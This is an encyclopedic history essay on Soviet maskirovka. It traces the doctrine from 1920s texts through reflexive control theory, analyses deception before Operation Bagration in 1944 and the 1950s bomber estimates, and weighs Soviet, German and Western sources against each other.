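# Soviet maskirovka and the study of strategic denial and deception

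## What maskirovka means and how Soviet doctrine developed

Maskirovka, from a Russian word for masking or disguise, is the Soviet and Russian military term for all measures that conceal an army's forces and plans or mislead an opponent about them. Russian officers first used the term for camouflage, such as nets, paint and cut branches. Over the twentieth century, Soviet military writers widened it to include dummy tanks, invented radio traffic, feints, false documents and eventually diplomacy. Such measures contributed to Soviet victories at Stalingrad and in Belorussia during the Second World War. Soviet and later Russian governments continued to use them in peacetime, most famously when shipping nuclear missiles to Cuba in 1962 and seizing Crimea in 2014. Western scholars and intelligence agencies study the same activities under the name denial and deception.

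### The dummy army at Yukhnov

The Red Army ran its first separately planned deception operation in the summer of 1942. Two of its fronts (a front is roughly an army group) were about to attack the Germans around Rzhev, west of Moscow. Georgy Zhukov, who commanded the Western Front, decided to stage a fake build-up about 200 kilometres to the south, near the town of Yukhnov. *Camouflage* (Matsulenko, Beketov and colleagues, 1989), a US Air Force translation of two Soviet works of the 1970s, reports that the operation used four maskirovka companies, three rifle companies, 122 vehicles, nine light tanks and eleven radios. The men prepared 833 dummy tanks, guns, trucks and field kitchens.

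At night, teams laid out a column of dummy tanks and trucks along a road, as if it had just unloaded from the railway. They left it there until a German aircraft had seen it, then packed it up and set it out somewhere else. In the false assembly areas, they drove real tanks around to leave tracks, towed dummies behind them and lit fires after dark, while radio operators exchanged coded messages with higher headquarters. When bombers came, the crews set off bottles of fuel beside the dummies to simulate hits and fired back with rifles and machine guns. German aircraft dropped leaflets on the false areas fifteen times. On 22 August, 25 bombers attacked the railway station at Myatlevo, where the fictitious army was supposedly unloading.

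Matsulenko and colleagues report only that the German command responded by increasing its force south of Yukhnov. Western accounts specify that three panzer divisions and one motorised infantry division of XL Panzer Corps moved into the area. Meanwhile, German intelligence missed the two Soviet armies massing opposite Rzhev, which attacked on 4 August and advanced 40 kilometres in two days. Pirnie (1985), in *Soviet Deception Operations during World War II*, nonetheless writes that the offensive made "only slow progress". Both descriptions can be right, since the Western Front's troops did not reach the railway between Rzhev and Vyazma until 6 September. The deception gave Zhukov a good start, but later progress depended on ordinary hard fighting.

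This case illustrates most of the subject's vocabulary. Moving the real armies at night and through thick forest was denial, which means keeping true information from an opponent by secrecy, camouflage or blocking observation. Creating the sham army was deception, which means deliberately leading an opponent to a false belief. An opponent's own mistake is not deception. According to Pirnie, Stalin received reports in 1941 of the coming German invasion and took them for a Western trick to drag him into war. Pirnie calls this self-deception, but if nobody planted the idea, it was simply a catastrophic error.

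German commanders learned about the Yukhnov sector through several collection channels, which are ways of gathering information such as aerial photography, signals interception or human agents. These channels pick up signatures, the observable traces that reveal an activity. A tank force leaves track marks, lights fires, sends a good deal of coded radio traffic and shoots at aircraft. Zhukov's men produced all of these signatures in the false areas, presumably because the Germans would have doubted a photograph of a hundred tanks if they had intercepted no radio traffic from them. This took more soldiers than the planners had allowed for, and the planners concluded afterwards that every false area should have had its own rifle company, three working tanks and half a dozen anti-aircraft weapons.

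A cover story, which Soviet services called a legend, is a false but plausible explanation for activity that cannot be hidden. The Yukhnov operation had none, but Zhukov had used one three years earlier against the Japanese at Khalkhin Gol, on the Mongolian border. He could not conceal that supplies were arriving and men were working, so he made it look as if his army was preparing to defend. His staff sent out requests for bunker materials, broadcast the sound of pile-drivers and distributed a pamphlet on what the Soviet soldier must know in defence. Armstrong (1989), in *Soviet Operational Deception*, quotes the Japanese command's later admission that intelligence at every level had given it no reason to expect an offensive on such a scale.

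Deceptions also differ in what they are meant to make the opponent believe. The deception at Yukhnov was misdirection, meant to make the Germans confident of one particular falsehood, an attack in the wrong place. Ambiguity-increasing deception adds plausible alternatives, so that the opponent is less sure of the truth. In January 1942 the Northwestern Front made one real attack between Toropets and Kholm and simulated two others in a zone 100 kilometres wide. According to Matsulenko and colleagues, the Germans dispersed their reserves. This could work without convincing the Germans of either false attack, as long as they could not rule them out.

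### The doctrinal texts

The Russian army taught maskirovka before the Soviet state existed, but sources disagree about when its school closed. Thomas (2004) writes in *Russia's Reflexive Control Theory and the Military* that the school existed by 1904 and was disbanded in 1929, while the article *Maskirovka – The Art of Deception à la Russe* dates the closure to the Revolution. In *A Deception Primer for the Fledgling Red Army*, Glantz (2016) describes a February 1923 issue of *Krasnyi maskirovshchik* (roughly "Red deceiver"), published by a council of the Higher Schools of Military Maskirovka. Schools of that name were therefore operating more than five years after the Revolution, which makes 1929 look like the better date. However, the imperial school may have closed and the Red Army opened a successor.

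The magazine mixes drawings of a camouflaged gun and bridge from the autumn manoeuvres of 1922 with poems, notes on smoke, and the comic adventures of Trosha and Prosha, two soldiers who fool everybody. A slogan on its cover describes maskirovka as the Red Army's sword as well as its shield. This already contains the main idea of later doctrine, which is that hiding protects an army and misleading the enemy helps it attack. Glantz connects the interest in maskirovka with poverty, since the Bolsheviks had just fought a civil war with few resources and needed anything that would make a weak army more effective.

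A 1924 directive for higher commands turned the slogan into four principles for deception in operations: activity, naturalness, diversity and continuity. Later Soviet practice makes their meaning fairly clear. Activity means building a false picture as well as hiding the true one. Naturalness means making the false thing look the way an enemy expects the real thing to look. Diversity means avoiding repetition, because "Any pattern will be discovered," as Matsulenko and colleagues put it. Continuity means never stopping the effort, because an army that falls silent only before an attack reveals that the attack is coming.

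The Field Regulations of 1929 added surprise as a purpose of maskirovka, because it "has a stunning effect on the enemy", and required troops to carry out every operation with the greatest concealment and speed. By 1936 the regulations also listed methods, which Armstrong quotes, including the secret concentration of forces, concealed artillery preparations, and the use of night, smoke screens and radio silence. According to Glantz, every operational plan had to include a maskirovka plan by the middle of the decade. Draft regulations of 1939 extended the duty to commanders of every grade, who had to see to maskirovka without waiting for special orders.

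Soviet forces put very little of this doctrine into practice after Germany invaded. In September 1941 the chief of the General Staff complained in a directive that staffs treated maskirovka as a way to protect men and equipment from German reconnaissance and rarely tried to plant false ideas. Tanks and guns were left in colours that stood out against the ground. Armstrong points to Stalin's purge as a cause, since it had removed the senior officers who drafted the regulations of the 1930s. The same directive also reported some lucky successes. In July German aircraft had bombed a false fuel depot near Staraya Toropa and left the poorly camouflaged real one nearby alone.

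The Field Regulations of 1943 made maskirovka a command responsibility. Pirnie explains how this worked at a headquarters. A commander received a task, heard his staff's suggestions and announced a short decision, often a map overlay with a few paragraphs, from which the staff wrote the full plan. Because maskirovka was part of that decision, the engineers, gunners and signallers all had to plan around it, and the engineers could no longer just add nets and paint once everything else was fixed.

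The meaning of maskirovka later broadened, as two encyclopedia entries show. The 1944 Soviet Military Encyclopedia defines it as a means of securing combat operations and the daily life of the forces, consisting of measures to mislead the enemy about the location and strength of troops. The 1978 entry largely repeats this definition but extends it to national policy. There, strategic maskirovka is meant to mislead an enemy about political and military capabilities, intentions and timing, and it includes political, economic and diplomatic measures.

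### Kinds of measure and levels of command

Writers on the subject usually sort the measures into five kinds.

- Concealment (*sokrytiye*) hides what is there. In 1943 Soviet engineers built 22 bridges across two Ukrainian rivers with the roadway 20 to 30 centimetres under water, so that tanks could cross and pilots saw only a river.
- Imitation (*imitatsiya*) puts up objects that are not what they seem. On a false airfield behind the Western Front in the winter of 1942, soldiers moulded aircraft out of snow and drew wheel tracks with special sleds. The Germans dropped 60 bombs on it.
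- Simulation (*simulyatsiya*) fakes an activity. That February the 20th Army exploded TNT charges to sound like guns and played tank engines through loudspeakers on one flank, while it prepared to attack from the other.
- Disinformation (*dezinformatsiya*) plants false statements. In January 1942 the Southern Front's radio operators invented the advance of five rifle divisions.
- Demonstrative manoeuvres (*demonstrativnyye manevry*) use real troops for show. On the Lama River the artillery opened fire first in the zone of two brigades that were not making the main attack.

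The boundaries between the methods are loose. Pirnie finds only four in the 1939 regulations, with dummies and faked activity both counted as simulation, and at Yukhnov the two were clearly a single task. Dividing maskirovka by level of command is more useful because it shows who is responsible for what. Units up to a division or corps carry out tactical maskirovka, which is mostly concealment. Armies and fronts carry out operational maskirovka, hiding the place, time and strength of an attack. The Supreme High Command and the General Staff carry out strategic maskirovka, misleading the enemy about a whole campaign, as they did before the Belorussian offensive of 1944. Beaumont (1982), in *Maskirovka*, notes that "strategic" here means only larger in scale, whereas an American officer of the time would have thought of nuclear weapons.

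Each level depends on the one below it. A plan made at front headquarters cannot hide an army if drivers use their headlights. In May 1942, for example, the Southwestern Front moved large numbers of troops near Kharkov without proper secrecy. Marshal Moskalenko, who was there, later wrote that it was no surprise the Germans guessed what was coming.

Six months later, before the encirclement of the German Sixth Army at Stalingrad, all the levels worked together reasonably well. The General Staff coordinated several fronts. Trains brought heavy equipment forward under tarpaulins, army newspapers printed articles about defence, and in one town camouflage companies made an ammunition dump look like a farming village. Most soldiers of the tank corps that was to lead the breakthrough learned their mission the evening before. Concealment was far from perfect, and German pilots saw new units south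 of the Don and bombed the crossings from 10 November. But German intelligence failed to grasp the scale of the preparations. On 12 November its analysts expected limited attacks on the Romanian army holding the flank, and a week later an entire tank army came through it. Hitler's refusal to believe in Soviet reserves also helped the deception succeed, though it is hard to say how much.

Accounts of these operations can differ even on simple facts. Pirnie counts 22 bridges over the Don, five of them false, while other histories list five of the 22 as real and seventeen as false.

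### Reflexive control

From the early 1960s, some Soviet theorists tried to describe deception as a way of steering decisions, which they called reflexive control. Vladimir Lefebvre, its best-known theorist, defined it as a process in which one enemy "transmits the reasons or bases for making decisions to another". In Thomas's fuller definition, the initiator passes specially prepared information to a partner or opponent so that the recipient voluntarily makes the decision the initiator has chosen.

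A commander bases his decisions on a picture of the situation drawn from intelligence reports. He sorts those reports with what the theorists call a filter, the concepts, knowledge and experience by which he tells true from false and useful from useless. An opponent who wants to control him studies the filter for a weakness and supplies information that will pass through it. The commander then does the remaining reasoning himself. At Yukhnov the Germans followed the sensible rule that armour should go where enemy armour is gathering. Zhukov did not need to change that rule, because he could give them a false impression of where Soviet armour was gathering and let them apply the rule to it.

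Colonel S. Leonenko, one of the military writers Thomas discusses, ranked each side in a conflict by its "degree of reflex", meaning how far its planning accounts for the other side's thinking. If side A plans without regard to what B will do, A's degree is zero. If A models B's behaviour but assumes that B takes no account of A, A's degree is one. If A allows for B reasoning at the first degree, A's degree is two, and so on. The side with the higher degree has the better chance of winning. By this measure, the German staff near Yukhnov was at one because it read Soviet intentions from Soviet positions, and Zhukov was at two because he counted on the Germans doing so. A German officer who asked whether the tanks had been placed there for him to see would have been at three.

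Reflexive control is broader than maskirovka in that the information does not have to be false. Major General M. D. Ionov divided its methods into four groups. One is pressure by force, such as ultimatums, raised alert levels or a real show of strength. Another is false information about the situation, such as mock installations or papers lost on purpose. A third is influencing the opponent's decision procedure, for example by publishing a distorted doctrine or by holding exercises so regularly that they come to look routine. The last is changing the time available for a decision, by attacking unexpectedly or by offering a misleading historical parallel that leads the opponent to decide hastily. Leaving an encircled enemy a way out is also reflexive control, even if the way out is real.

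The value of reflexive control theory is disputed. Thomas reports that some Russians regard the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile defence programme of the 1980s, as a classic case because it pushed the Soviet Union into ruinous spending. A weakness of the theory is that nearly any decision that turns out badly can be described this way afterwards. Its standing in Russia is also uncertain. Kamphuis (2018) contrasts Thomas, who holds that the concept differs from any Western one, with the researcher Keir Giles, who finds that Russian writers have partly replaced the phrase with "perception management", a term borrowed from the West. The two may disagree less than this suggests, since Thomas's 2004 article calls reflexive control close in meaning to perception management, with more stress on controlling the opponent than on managing him.

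### The Western term

American officers were slow to see that maskirovka meant more than camouflage. A US Army glossary of 1955 translated it as "camouflage; concealment; disguise". In 1989 the Air Force translators of Matsulenko's history still wrote "camouflage" throughout, calling even an operation with eleven radios and a fictitious army a "camouflage operation". The researcher Barton Whaley had been collecting historical cases of deception since the 1960s. Beaumont, writing for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment in 1982, used the phrase "camouflage, concealment and deception". The term "denial and deception" took hold in the 1980s, as Western analysts looked for a general framework and drew partly on what they knew of Soviet practice.

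The framework separates denial from deception, which Soviet writers kept together. Before the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, the Japanese navy practised denial by changing its radio call signs twice within a month. The Japanese foreign ministry practised deception by announcing that a liner would sail to California on 2 December to collect Japanese citizens. A Soviet staff officer would have called both maskirovka and put them in one plan. The distinction is useful to an analyst on the receiving end because denial leaves evidence missing while deception puts false evidence in its place, and noticing each takes different habits of mind.

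The definitions also differ on whether deception has to succeed. Hamilton (1986), in *Deception in Soviet military doctrine and operations*, adopts a distinction from the American scholars Donald Daniel and Katherine Herbig, under which someone who tells a false story that nobody believes has lied but has not deceived anyone. On this view, deception is an effect on an audience. The Soviet definitions describe what the deceiver's side does, so a dummy bridge is maskirovka whether or not anybody bombs it. Measuring how often deception works requires counting all attempts, as the Soviet definitions do, because counting only the cases in which an opponent was fooled would give a success rate of 100 per cent.

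### A Russian tradition or a Russian name

Many Western authors treat maskirovka as peculiarly Russian. The US Army monograph *A Little Masquerade* calls it a "complex Russian cultural phenomenon" with roots in Russian society. Hamilton traces the habit to the Mongols and thinks that a people's ethnic character governs its inclination to deceive. In *The Soviet Theory of Reflexive Control in Historical and Psychocultural Perspective*, an openly exploratory study, Chotikul (1986) looks for the origins of reflexive control in Russian traditions of lying and even in the swaddling of infants. Beaumont asks whether maskirovka might be "old wine in new bottles", then argues from wartime cases that the Soviet ability was unique.

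The evidence for a Russian national gift for deception is weak. Beaumont relies on German veterans, who wrote of the Russian soldier's close understanding of nature and talent for disappearing into the ground. But these officers were explaining their own defeat, and it was easier to credit the enemy's cunning than to admit to bad intelligence. The record of 1941 and early 1942 also counts against their account, since the chief of the General Staff had to issue a directive to get the army's tanks painted the right colour. Deception is not confined to Russia either. Sun Tzu called all warfare deception some 2,400 years ago, and in 1943 British intelligence floated a corpse with forged papers towards the Germans to draw attention away from Sicily. Hamilton cites the Allied landing in Normandy as a classic example.

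Armstrong makes a more modest claim that is easier to defend. He writes that maskirovka only partly matches the Western idea of deception, because it also covers camouflage, concealment, cover, misinformation and the security of one's own operations. Glantz would add that Soviet circumstances also differed, since a weaker army has more to gain from deception, and he sees the same motive in Russia today.

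Soviet maskirovka does seem distinctive in how it was administered. The Red Army had schools for it and made it a compulsory part of operational plans, and after the war its historians searched the archives to work out what had succeeded. Russian has another word, *khitrost*, for a commander's personal cunning, so maskirovka can mean the work of an organisation. Western forces were also capable of organised deception. Hamilton ran a deception programme for the US Air Force's Tactical Air Command from 1981 to 1984, with a deception officer at every level down to the wing, and he thought the US Navy practised deception against Soviet ships almost every day. He complained that most armies learn deception in one war and forget it by the next. The Soviet army had an advantage because it wrote its methods down and kept teaching them, but any army could do the same.

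## Belorussia, 1944: hiding the preparation of an offensive

Two years after the sham army at Yukhnov, the Red Army used similar methods across a whole theatre of war. On 22 June 1944 it opened Operation Bagration, an offensive against German Army Group Centre in Belorussia. Pirnie puts the German loss at about 25 divisions and 350,000 men, and regards the operation as the greatest success of Soviet wartime maskirovka. *Stratagem* (Whaley, 1969) includes it among more than a hundred case studies of surprise and deception. The operation deserves much of this reputation, but German records suggest that the deception was less complete than its admirers say, and that the dummies mattered less than the concealment.

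### What had to be hidden

In April 1944 the Soviet leadership weighed three plans for the summer. The Red Army could continue into the Balkans, strike north from Ukraine to the Baltic and cut off everything in between, or attack Army Group Centre directly. Stalin approved the third because it was feasible and could still lead to decisive results, according to Connor's *Analysis of Deep Attack Operations* (1987). German intelligence had worked out the first two options but did not worry much about the third, because Army Group Centre had held its ground all winter, the terrain on its front hindered large tank forces, and all five known Soviet tank armies were in Ukraine.

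By this date the Red Army was clearly the stronger side, but its lead along the whole front was only about two to one in men and slightly less in tanks. The Stavka, the Soviet supreme command, judged that too small for attacking everywhere at once. It built up a superiority of about ten to one at the points chosen for the breakthrough, which meant bringing in troops and tanks from elsewhere. If the Germans noticed the buildup in time, they could move their own reserves to meet it, so the Red Army took great trouble to hide it.

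Connor lists what had to move: five ordinary armies, two tank armies, four mechanised and cavalry corps, eleven aviation corps and 210,000 replacements for units already in place. About 5,000 trains, averaging fifty wagons, carried the troops and their supplies, including 900,000 tonnes of artillery ammunition and 1.2 million tonnes of fuel and lubricants. In *The Collapse of the Center*, a chapter of the US Army's official history, Ziemke (1968) counts more than 75,000 wagonloads between 1 and 22 June alone. When the build-up ended, 1.2 million Soviet combat troops with 4,000 tanks, 24,400 guns and mortars and 5,300 aircraft faced an army group of slightly over 700,000. The number of Soviet tanks and self-propelled guns had risen by 300 per cent in under two months.

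According to Ziemke, most of the extra strength went into units already at the front, and the Stavka inserted only three new armies. This made the build-up easier to hide. A division that receives 2,000 recruits keeps its number, sector and radio operators, so an enemy who counts divisions may see no change.

### The plan

At first only six men knew the whole plan: Stalin, his deputy Zhukov, the chief of the General Staff Vasilevsky, the staff officers Antonov and Shtemenko, and Shtemenko's deputy. The circle later widened to include a few officers at each front headquarters.

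According to Pirnie, German intelligence at this stage of the war relied mainly on radio interception, aerial photographs and agents in territory Germany had once occupied. Patrols and prisoners supplied further detail. The Soviet measures are best understood in light of these sources.

To counter radio interception, the Stavka ordered newly arrived units to keep radio silence. Until the attack began, headquarters communicated mostly by telephone wire and courier. A directive of 29 May required all redeployments to take place at night and all troops to hide by day, so that aerial photographs would not reveal them. Small groups could move in daylight only when weather grounded aircraft. The directive also forbade anti-aircraft units to open massed fire on a single reconnaissance plane, presumably because a pilot could infer from heavy fire that there was something below worth protecting. Officers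 inspected the camouflage every day and reported on it to the front commander.

To keep out patrols and agents, the fronts closed a zone 25 kilometres deep behind their lines, and the directive banned contact with civilians. The zone ran along the entire Eastern Front, because closing it only in Belorussia would have shown the Germans where the offensive was being prepared.

Information from prisoners was harder to control, since any army in contact with its enemy loses a few men to capture. The directive therefore barred newly arrived pilots from flying reconnaissance over German territory. Commanders told their soldiers that they were to defend their sector and would join in only after the main offensive had started further south. A captured rifleman could repeat this in good faith. His account would have matched what the Germans saw from their trenches, because Soviet troops were building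 field fortifications and laying false minefields in the sectors chosen for the assault. Stalin also spoke of defence in his public statements on May Day.

The planners hid only part of the preparations because, as Connor points out, an empty landscape would have been as revealing as a crowded one. They left visible what the Germans already knew about and what they wanted the Germans to see. Preparations opposite Orsha and Mogilev, and on the eastern approach to Bobruisk, stayed fairly visible. The planners took far more care to hide the forces that would go round the towns, including the 6th Guards Army, which shifted sideways to a position north-west of Vitebsk, and the 28th Army, which moved into the marshy country south of Bobruisk. A German officer who saw only the visible preparations would have expected frontal attacks on the towns, when the plan was to encircle their garrisons.

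The General Staff also staged two false threats far from Belorussia. On 3 May it ordered the 3rd Ukrainian Front to simulate eight or nine divisions north of Kishinev, near the Romanian end of the line, and the 3rd Baltic Front to stage a similar display near Pskov. Both displays were to run from 5 to 15 June. The 3rd Ukrainian Front had to defend its dummy tanks with real anti-aircraft guns and fighter patrols, and to photograph the display from the air so that its staff could see what a German photo-interpreter would see.

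Another deception hid the departure of the 5th Guards Tank Army from the south. The front it left laid out five false assembly areas for tanks and twelve for artillery, along with seventeen fake fuel dumps and twelve fake ammunition points. Soldiers made track marks and broadcast engine noise. The tank army's staff left a script of radio messages, some deliberately encoded badly so that German listeners could read them.

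Some of the most useful decoys were real forces and operations. Three tank armies stayed in western Ukraine with the 1st Ukrainian Front, where the Germans expected to find them, and most of the long-range bombers stayed in the south, within range of targets in Belorussia. The Red Army also attacked Finland on 10 June. In the last days before the main assault, 60 detachments probed the German line along 1,000 kilometres of front. The four fronts then attacked on different days between 22 and 24 June, which made the offensive look at first like several local actions.

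### What German intelligence saw

The German army's eastern intelligence branch issued its summer forecast in the first week of May. The branch considered a Soviet thrust through Warsaw to the Baltic but judged that this demanded more tactical skill than the Red Army had. It therefore predicted that the main effort would go south, towards the Balkans, and that the front north of the Pripet Marshes, which was most of Army Group Centre's line, would stay quiet. On 12 May it added to the forecast a second large offensive, from western Ukraine towards Lvov, Lublin and Brest.

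Army Group Centre lost most of its armour because of this second forecast. Field Marshal Model, who commanded the neighbouring Army Group North Ukraine, asked Hitler for LVI Panzer Corps so that he could strike the Soviet concentration first. The intelligence branch then concluded from reports by Model's headquarters that the coming offensive would miss Army Group Centre completely. On 20 May Hitler gave Model the corps. Ziemke calculates that Army Group Centre gave up 6 per cent of its front but 88 per cent of its tanks, half its tank destroyers and a third of its heavy artillery. Its commander, Field Marshal Busch, did not protest.

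Ten days later the German Ninth Army reported a build-up north of Rogachev, the first the Germans had noticed opposite Army Group Centre. The build-up was real, but the intelligence branch's analysts knew that the Soviets built sham armies, and they dismissed the activity in early June as "apparently a deception". On 14 June the chief of staff of the Army High Command called the army groups together, having told them in advance that the meeting would not particularly concern Army Group Centre. There the head of the intelligence branch predicted an attack on Army Group Centre, but only as a preliminary to the big offensive he expected in western Ukraine.

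The table sets the German picture just before the attack beside the Soviet dispositions, using the figures of Connor and Ziemke.

| | German picture | Soviet dispositions |
|---|---|---|
| Divisions opposite Army Group Centre | 140 | 166 |
| Tank and mechanised corps there | 3 | 8 |
| Tanks there | 400 to 1,800 | 4,000 to 5,200 |
| Tank armies on the whole front | 5, all in the south | 6, one of them moved to Belorussia |
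| New armies inserted into the attacking fronts | none identified | 6th Guards, 28th and 5th Guards Tank |
| Place of the main blow | western Ukraine | Belorussia |

German intelligence found more than four-fifths of the Soviet divisions, if the two counts cover the same stretch of front, which is not certain. Its large errors were in the armour, which decided how far a breakthrough could go. Soviet tank strength had risen by 300 per cent to about 4,000, so it must have started near 1,000. The German tank estimate would have been reasonable for April, so the analysts seem to have missed most of the later increase.

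German analysts treated the position of the Soviet tank armies as one of the best guides to the next offensive, and they believed that there were five. The Stavka had raised a sixth, which replaced the 5th Guards Tank Army in the south when the 5th Guards left for Belorussia. The analysts could therefore still count five tank armies in the south and conclude that none was missing. They also failed to trace the armies that had just reconquered the Crimea, two of which were on their way to a reserve position near Smolensk. They noticed that Soviet air strength had grown in the south, but not that it had grown even more in the centre.

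The German armies at the front did considerably better. Third Panzer Army correctly expected a main attack south-east of Vitebsk. From 13 June it also noticed a concentration near the Orsha highway, because a Soviet artillery corps had been careless with its camouflage. On 16 June Fourth Army estimated that the attack would come on the 22nd. By the end of May Ninth Army had seen the preparations on the eastern approach to Bobruisk, as the Soviet planners intended. But by 12 June it had also detected the hidden attack from the south, which it rated as more dangerous.

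Accounts differ on whether these armies understood what they saw. Connor holds that they recognised local attacks but not the larger operation. Ziemke, however, quotes the war diary of Ninth Army's commander, General Jordan, who wrote on 22 June that his army had "felt bound to point out repeatedly" that this was the year's main Soviet offensive, aimed at the reconquest of Belorussia. Jordan was writing on the day the offensive began and had an obvious motive to record that he had been right. But he also refers to numerous conferences at which he had presented these views to the army group, and inventing those in an official diary would have been rash. Connor's judgement probably fits the other two armies better than Ninth Army.

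### How much the deception explains

The Germans expected a southern offensive before most of the deception took place. German intelligence made its forecast in the same week that the Soviet General Staff ordered the false concentrations, a month before any dummies were in place. In Ziemke's view, the winter fighting had already created the desired impression, and the Stavka only had to build up the centre without disturbing it.

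The transfer of LVI Panzer Corps on 20 May also came before the dummies. By then the Germans had seen heavy rail traffic and a build-up in western Ukraine, both of which were real. The three tank armies there attacked towards Lvov in July. Armstrong quotes Shtemenko, who helped to write the plan, describing the decision to leave them in place as "a kind of bluff". But the Lvov offensive needed those armies in Ukraine anyway, and Shtemenko was writing decades later, when he could make the arrangement look cleverer than it was. Model's wish for a larger command probably did as much to move the panzer corps as anything the Stavka planned.

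The sham near Kishinev seems to have achieved little. It simulated a threat to Romania, but German fears about Romania were fading while it ran. By the conference of 14 June, the day before the display was due to end, the High Command was more concerned with western Ukraine than with the predicted Balkan offensive. The display may have helped sustain the forecast of a secondary attack in the far south. It also drew German reconnaissance aircraft, according to Armstrong, and this could have justified the effort even if nobody believed the dummies were real.

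The Germans missed much of the Soviet preparation because they had too few aircraft to look for it. Armstrong writes that by 1944 the Luftwaffe could cover only small sectors of suspected importance at any one time. The High Command suspected the attack would come in the south, so it sent planes there and got fewer photographs of Belorussia that might have corrected its view. By one account, the air fleet supporting Army Group Centre had just 40 working fighters on 22 June. Connor goes further, saying that Soviet air superiority denied the Germans any use of aerial reconnaissance. This is surely too strong, since the Soviet directive regulated how gunners should treat lone German planes.

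Concealment appears to have been the most successful part of the deception. The Germans identified none of the three new armies before the attack. Third Panzer Army expected only a supporting attack north-west of Vitebsk, and the 6th Guards Army took it completely by surprise there. Concealment was weakest against human sources. Prisoners revealed that political officers were stressing the recovery of all Soviet territory as the first objective, and a captured pilot confirmed that Zhukov was in command. German agents also reported the mock-ups that covered the departure of the 5th Guards Tank Army. Although this part of the deception failed, German intelligence did not find out where the tank army had gone.

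Better intelligence might not have saved Army Group Centre. Third Panzer Army at Vitebsk misjudged the attack on its northern flank, while Ninth Army at Bobruisk had recognised both attacks on its front and had come close to the right date. Both lost their positions within days. Soviet troops encircled five divisions at Vitebsk and 70,000 men around Bobruisk. Hitler had ordered the army group to hold every position, and Busch had told his commanders in May to cut back work on defences in the rear. Jordan thought that his army could have stopped the offensive with a mobile defence and that his orders made this impossible. The two armies faced different forces on different ground, which limits the comparison, but it suggests that warning was of little use to commanders who had no authority to retreat and no reserves.

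The location of the German reserves is the best argument that the deception mattered. The two army groups in Ukraine had 18 panzer and panzer grenadier divisions between them, and Army Group Centre had three. If the High Command had believed Ninth Army in early June, it could have moved some of the 18 north before the attack. A few more armoured divisions would hardly have reversed the result against such odds, but they might have kept escape roads open for the troops who were encircled.

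### Glantz, Armstrong and their sources

The American officers who wrote the main English-language histories of these operations in the 1980s had to rely heavily on Soviet accounts. Armstrong writes that Soviet deception never removed every sign of a coming offensive, but that it "seriously skewed German intelligence estimates" and surprised German commanders as to the intent, scale and location of the attacks. He summarizes Belorussia only briefly, relying on Shtemenko for the Soviet plan and Ziemke for the German response.

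His detailed evidence comes from the Lvov offensive three weeks later, where he could compare Soviet claims with captured German maps. Marshal Konev's front built two fake tank concentrations on its southern wing. Its soldiers set up more than 450 dummy tanks and 568 dummy guns, and at night teams with torches walked along the roads to imitate columns of vehicles. Soviet writers claimed that the false areas drew 68 reconnaissance flights and 2,900 shells. But the German situation maps show no units there, and Konev admitted with regret that the enemy had not been fully deceived.

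Meanwhile the real 1st Guards Tank Army, with about 346 tanks and assault guns, moved some 225 kilometres north by night. German maps showed it in the south until 18 July, when it was already breaking through. Armstrong suggests that the sham may have created enough doubt to make the Germans place other tank armies too far south on their maps. That is possible, but night marches and radio silence would explain these errors even without the dummies.

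Glantz's *Soviet military deception in the Second World War* (1989) treats the subject at much greater length (644 pages). He also helped to edit an English translation of the Soviet General Staff's own study of the campaign, *Belorussia 1944* (2001). That study is good evidence of what the Red Army ordered and moved, but weaker evidence of what the Germans believed, because the Soviet command had no source of information on German headquarters comparable to Ultra, the British reading of German ciphers. Pirnie explains that Soviet officers judged their deceptions by their own reconnaissance, by questioning captured Germans and by the results of the battle. The results are a poor measure here, because the attackers had ten times as many tanks at the point of assault and would probably have broken through whether or not the Germans were deceived.

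Soviet and Russian writers have tended to claim more for the deception than Armstrong does. Domnin (2025), in *Operatsiya "Bagratsion"*, still describes the result as the total disinformation of the enemy, and considers this well covered by commanders' memoirs and historians. "Total" fairly describes the High Command's mistake about where the main blow would fall, but not the situation at Ninth Army, which on 20 June expected the attack in two days.

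## Khrushchev's missile bluff and the secret deployment to Cuba, 1955–1962

Before the Belorussian offensive, the Red Army tried to look weaker than it was. In the 1950s the Soviet leadership had more reason to look stronger, because the United States was well ahead in nuclear weapons and the means of delivering them. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet Communist Party leader, boasted for several years of long-range missiles that he mostly did not have. In 1962 he shipped real missiles to Cuba while denying it. American intelligence misjudged both situations at first, but Soviet deception explains more of the second mistake than of the first.

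### The bombers over Moscow

In April 1955 American observers in Moscow saw ten new four-engined jet bombers, which NATO called Bisons, rehearsing in formation for the May Day parade. The previous year's parade had included only one. According to *May Day* (1955), a briefing for the National Security Council published by the National Security Archive, the US Air Force reasoned that if ten were in the air, at least 17 must exist, so production must have begun in August 1954, about a year earlier than expected. It calculated that the factory would be producing 13 a month by the end of 1957 and would have built 247 by then.

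Rain cancelled the fly-past, but photographs of the rehearsals showed that at least 13 Bisons existed, according to the CIA's *May Day Fly-By Rained Out* (1955). The Air Force's figure of 17 was therefore reasonable, but its forecast of 247 depended on guesses about a factory that no American had entered.

A well-known story blames the inflated forecasts on a Soviet trick at the Aviation Day show that July, when the same bombers supposedly circled back past the stand so that foreign observers would count them twice. Arms Control Wonk (2012) tells this as fact, with the same ten bombers flying over six times. Fred Kaplan is more careful in a 1983 chapter that Bird and Bird reprint in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*. He writes that American attachés counted 28 Bisons on 13 July, in groups of ten, nine and nine, and adds in a footnote that some analysts later speculated about circling but nobody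 has ever confirmed it.

Even the count of 28 is doubtful. A CIA report on an Aviation Day show, apparently the same one, dates it to 3 July and lists only 12 Bisons. The Soviet air force had at least 13 by then and could have flown 12 without any trick. Kaplan also seems to place the April rehearsal a year too early, which is another reason to prefer the contemporary report. Soviet officials did want attention that summer. The CIA's *Soviet Aviation Show Off Plans* (1955) reports that Soviet engineers at a Toronto trade fair told Canadians the coming show would make American air power look obsolete. But the story that the bombers circled is undocumented, and it isn't needed to explain the forecasts, because the Air Force had already projected 247 Bisons in April.

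The bomber forecasts kept growing. The CIA's *Soviet Gross Capabilities for Attack on the US and Key Overseas Installations* (March 1956) credited the Soviet Union with about 40 Bisons and 35 Bears, which were turboprop heavy bombers. It predicted some 400 Bisons and 300 Bears by mid-1959, but admitted that the intelligence agencies lacked the evidence to estimate the planned size of the force with any confidence. According to Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, the Soviet Union never had more than 150 heavy bombers, plus 50 fitted out as tankers.

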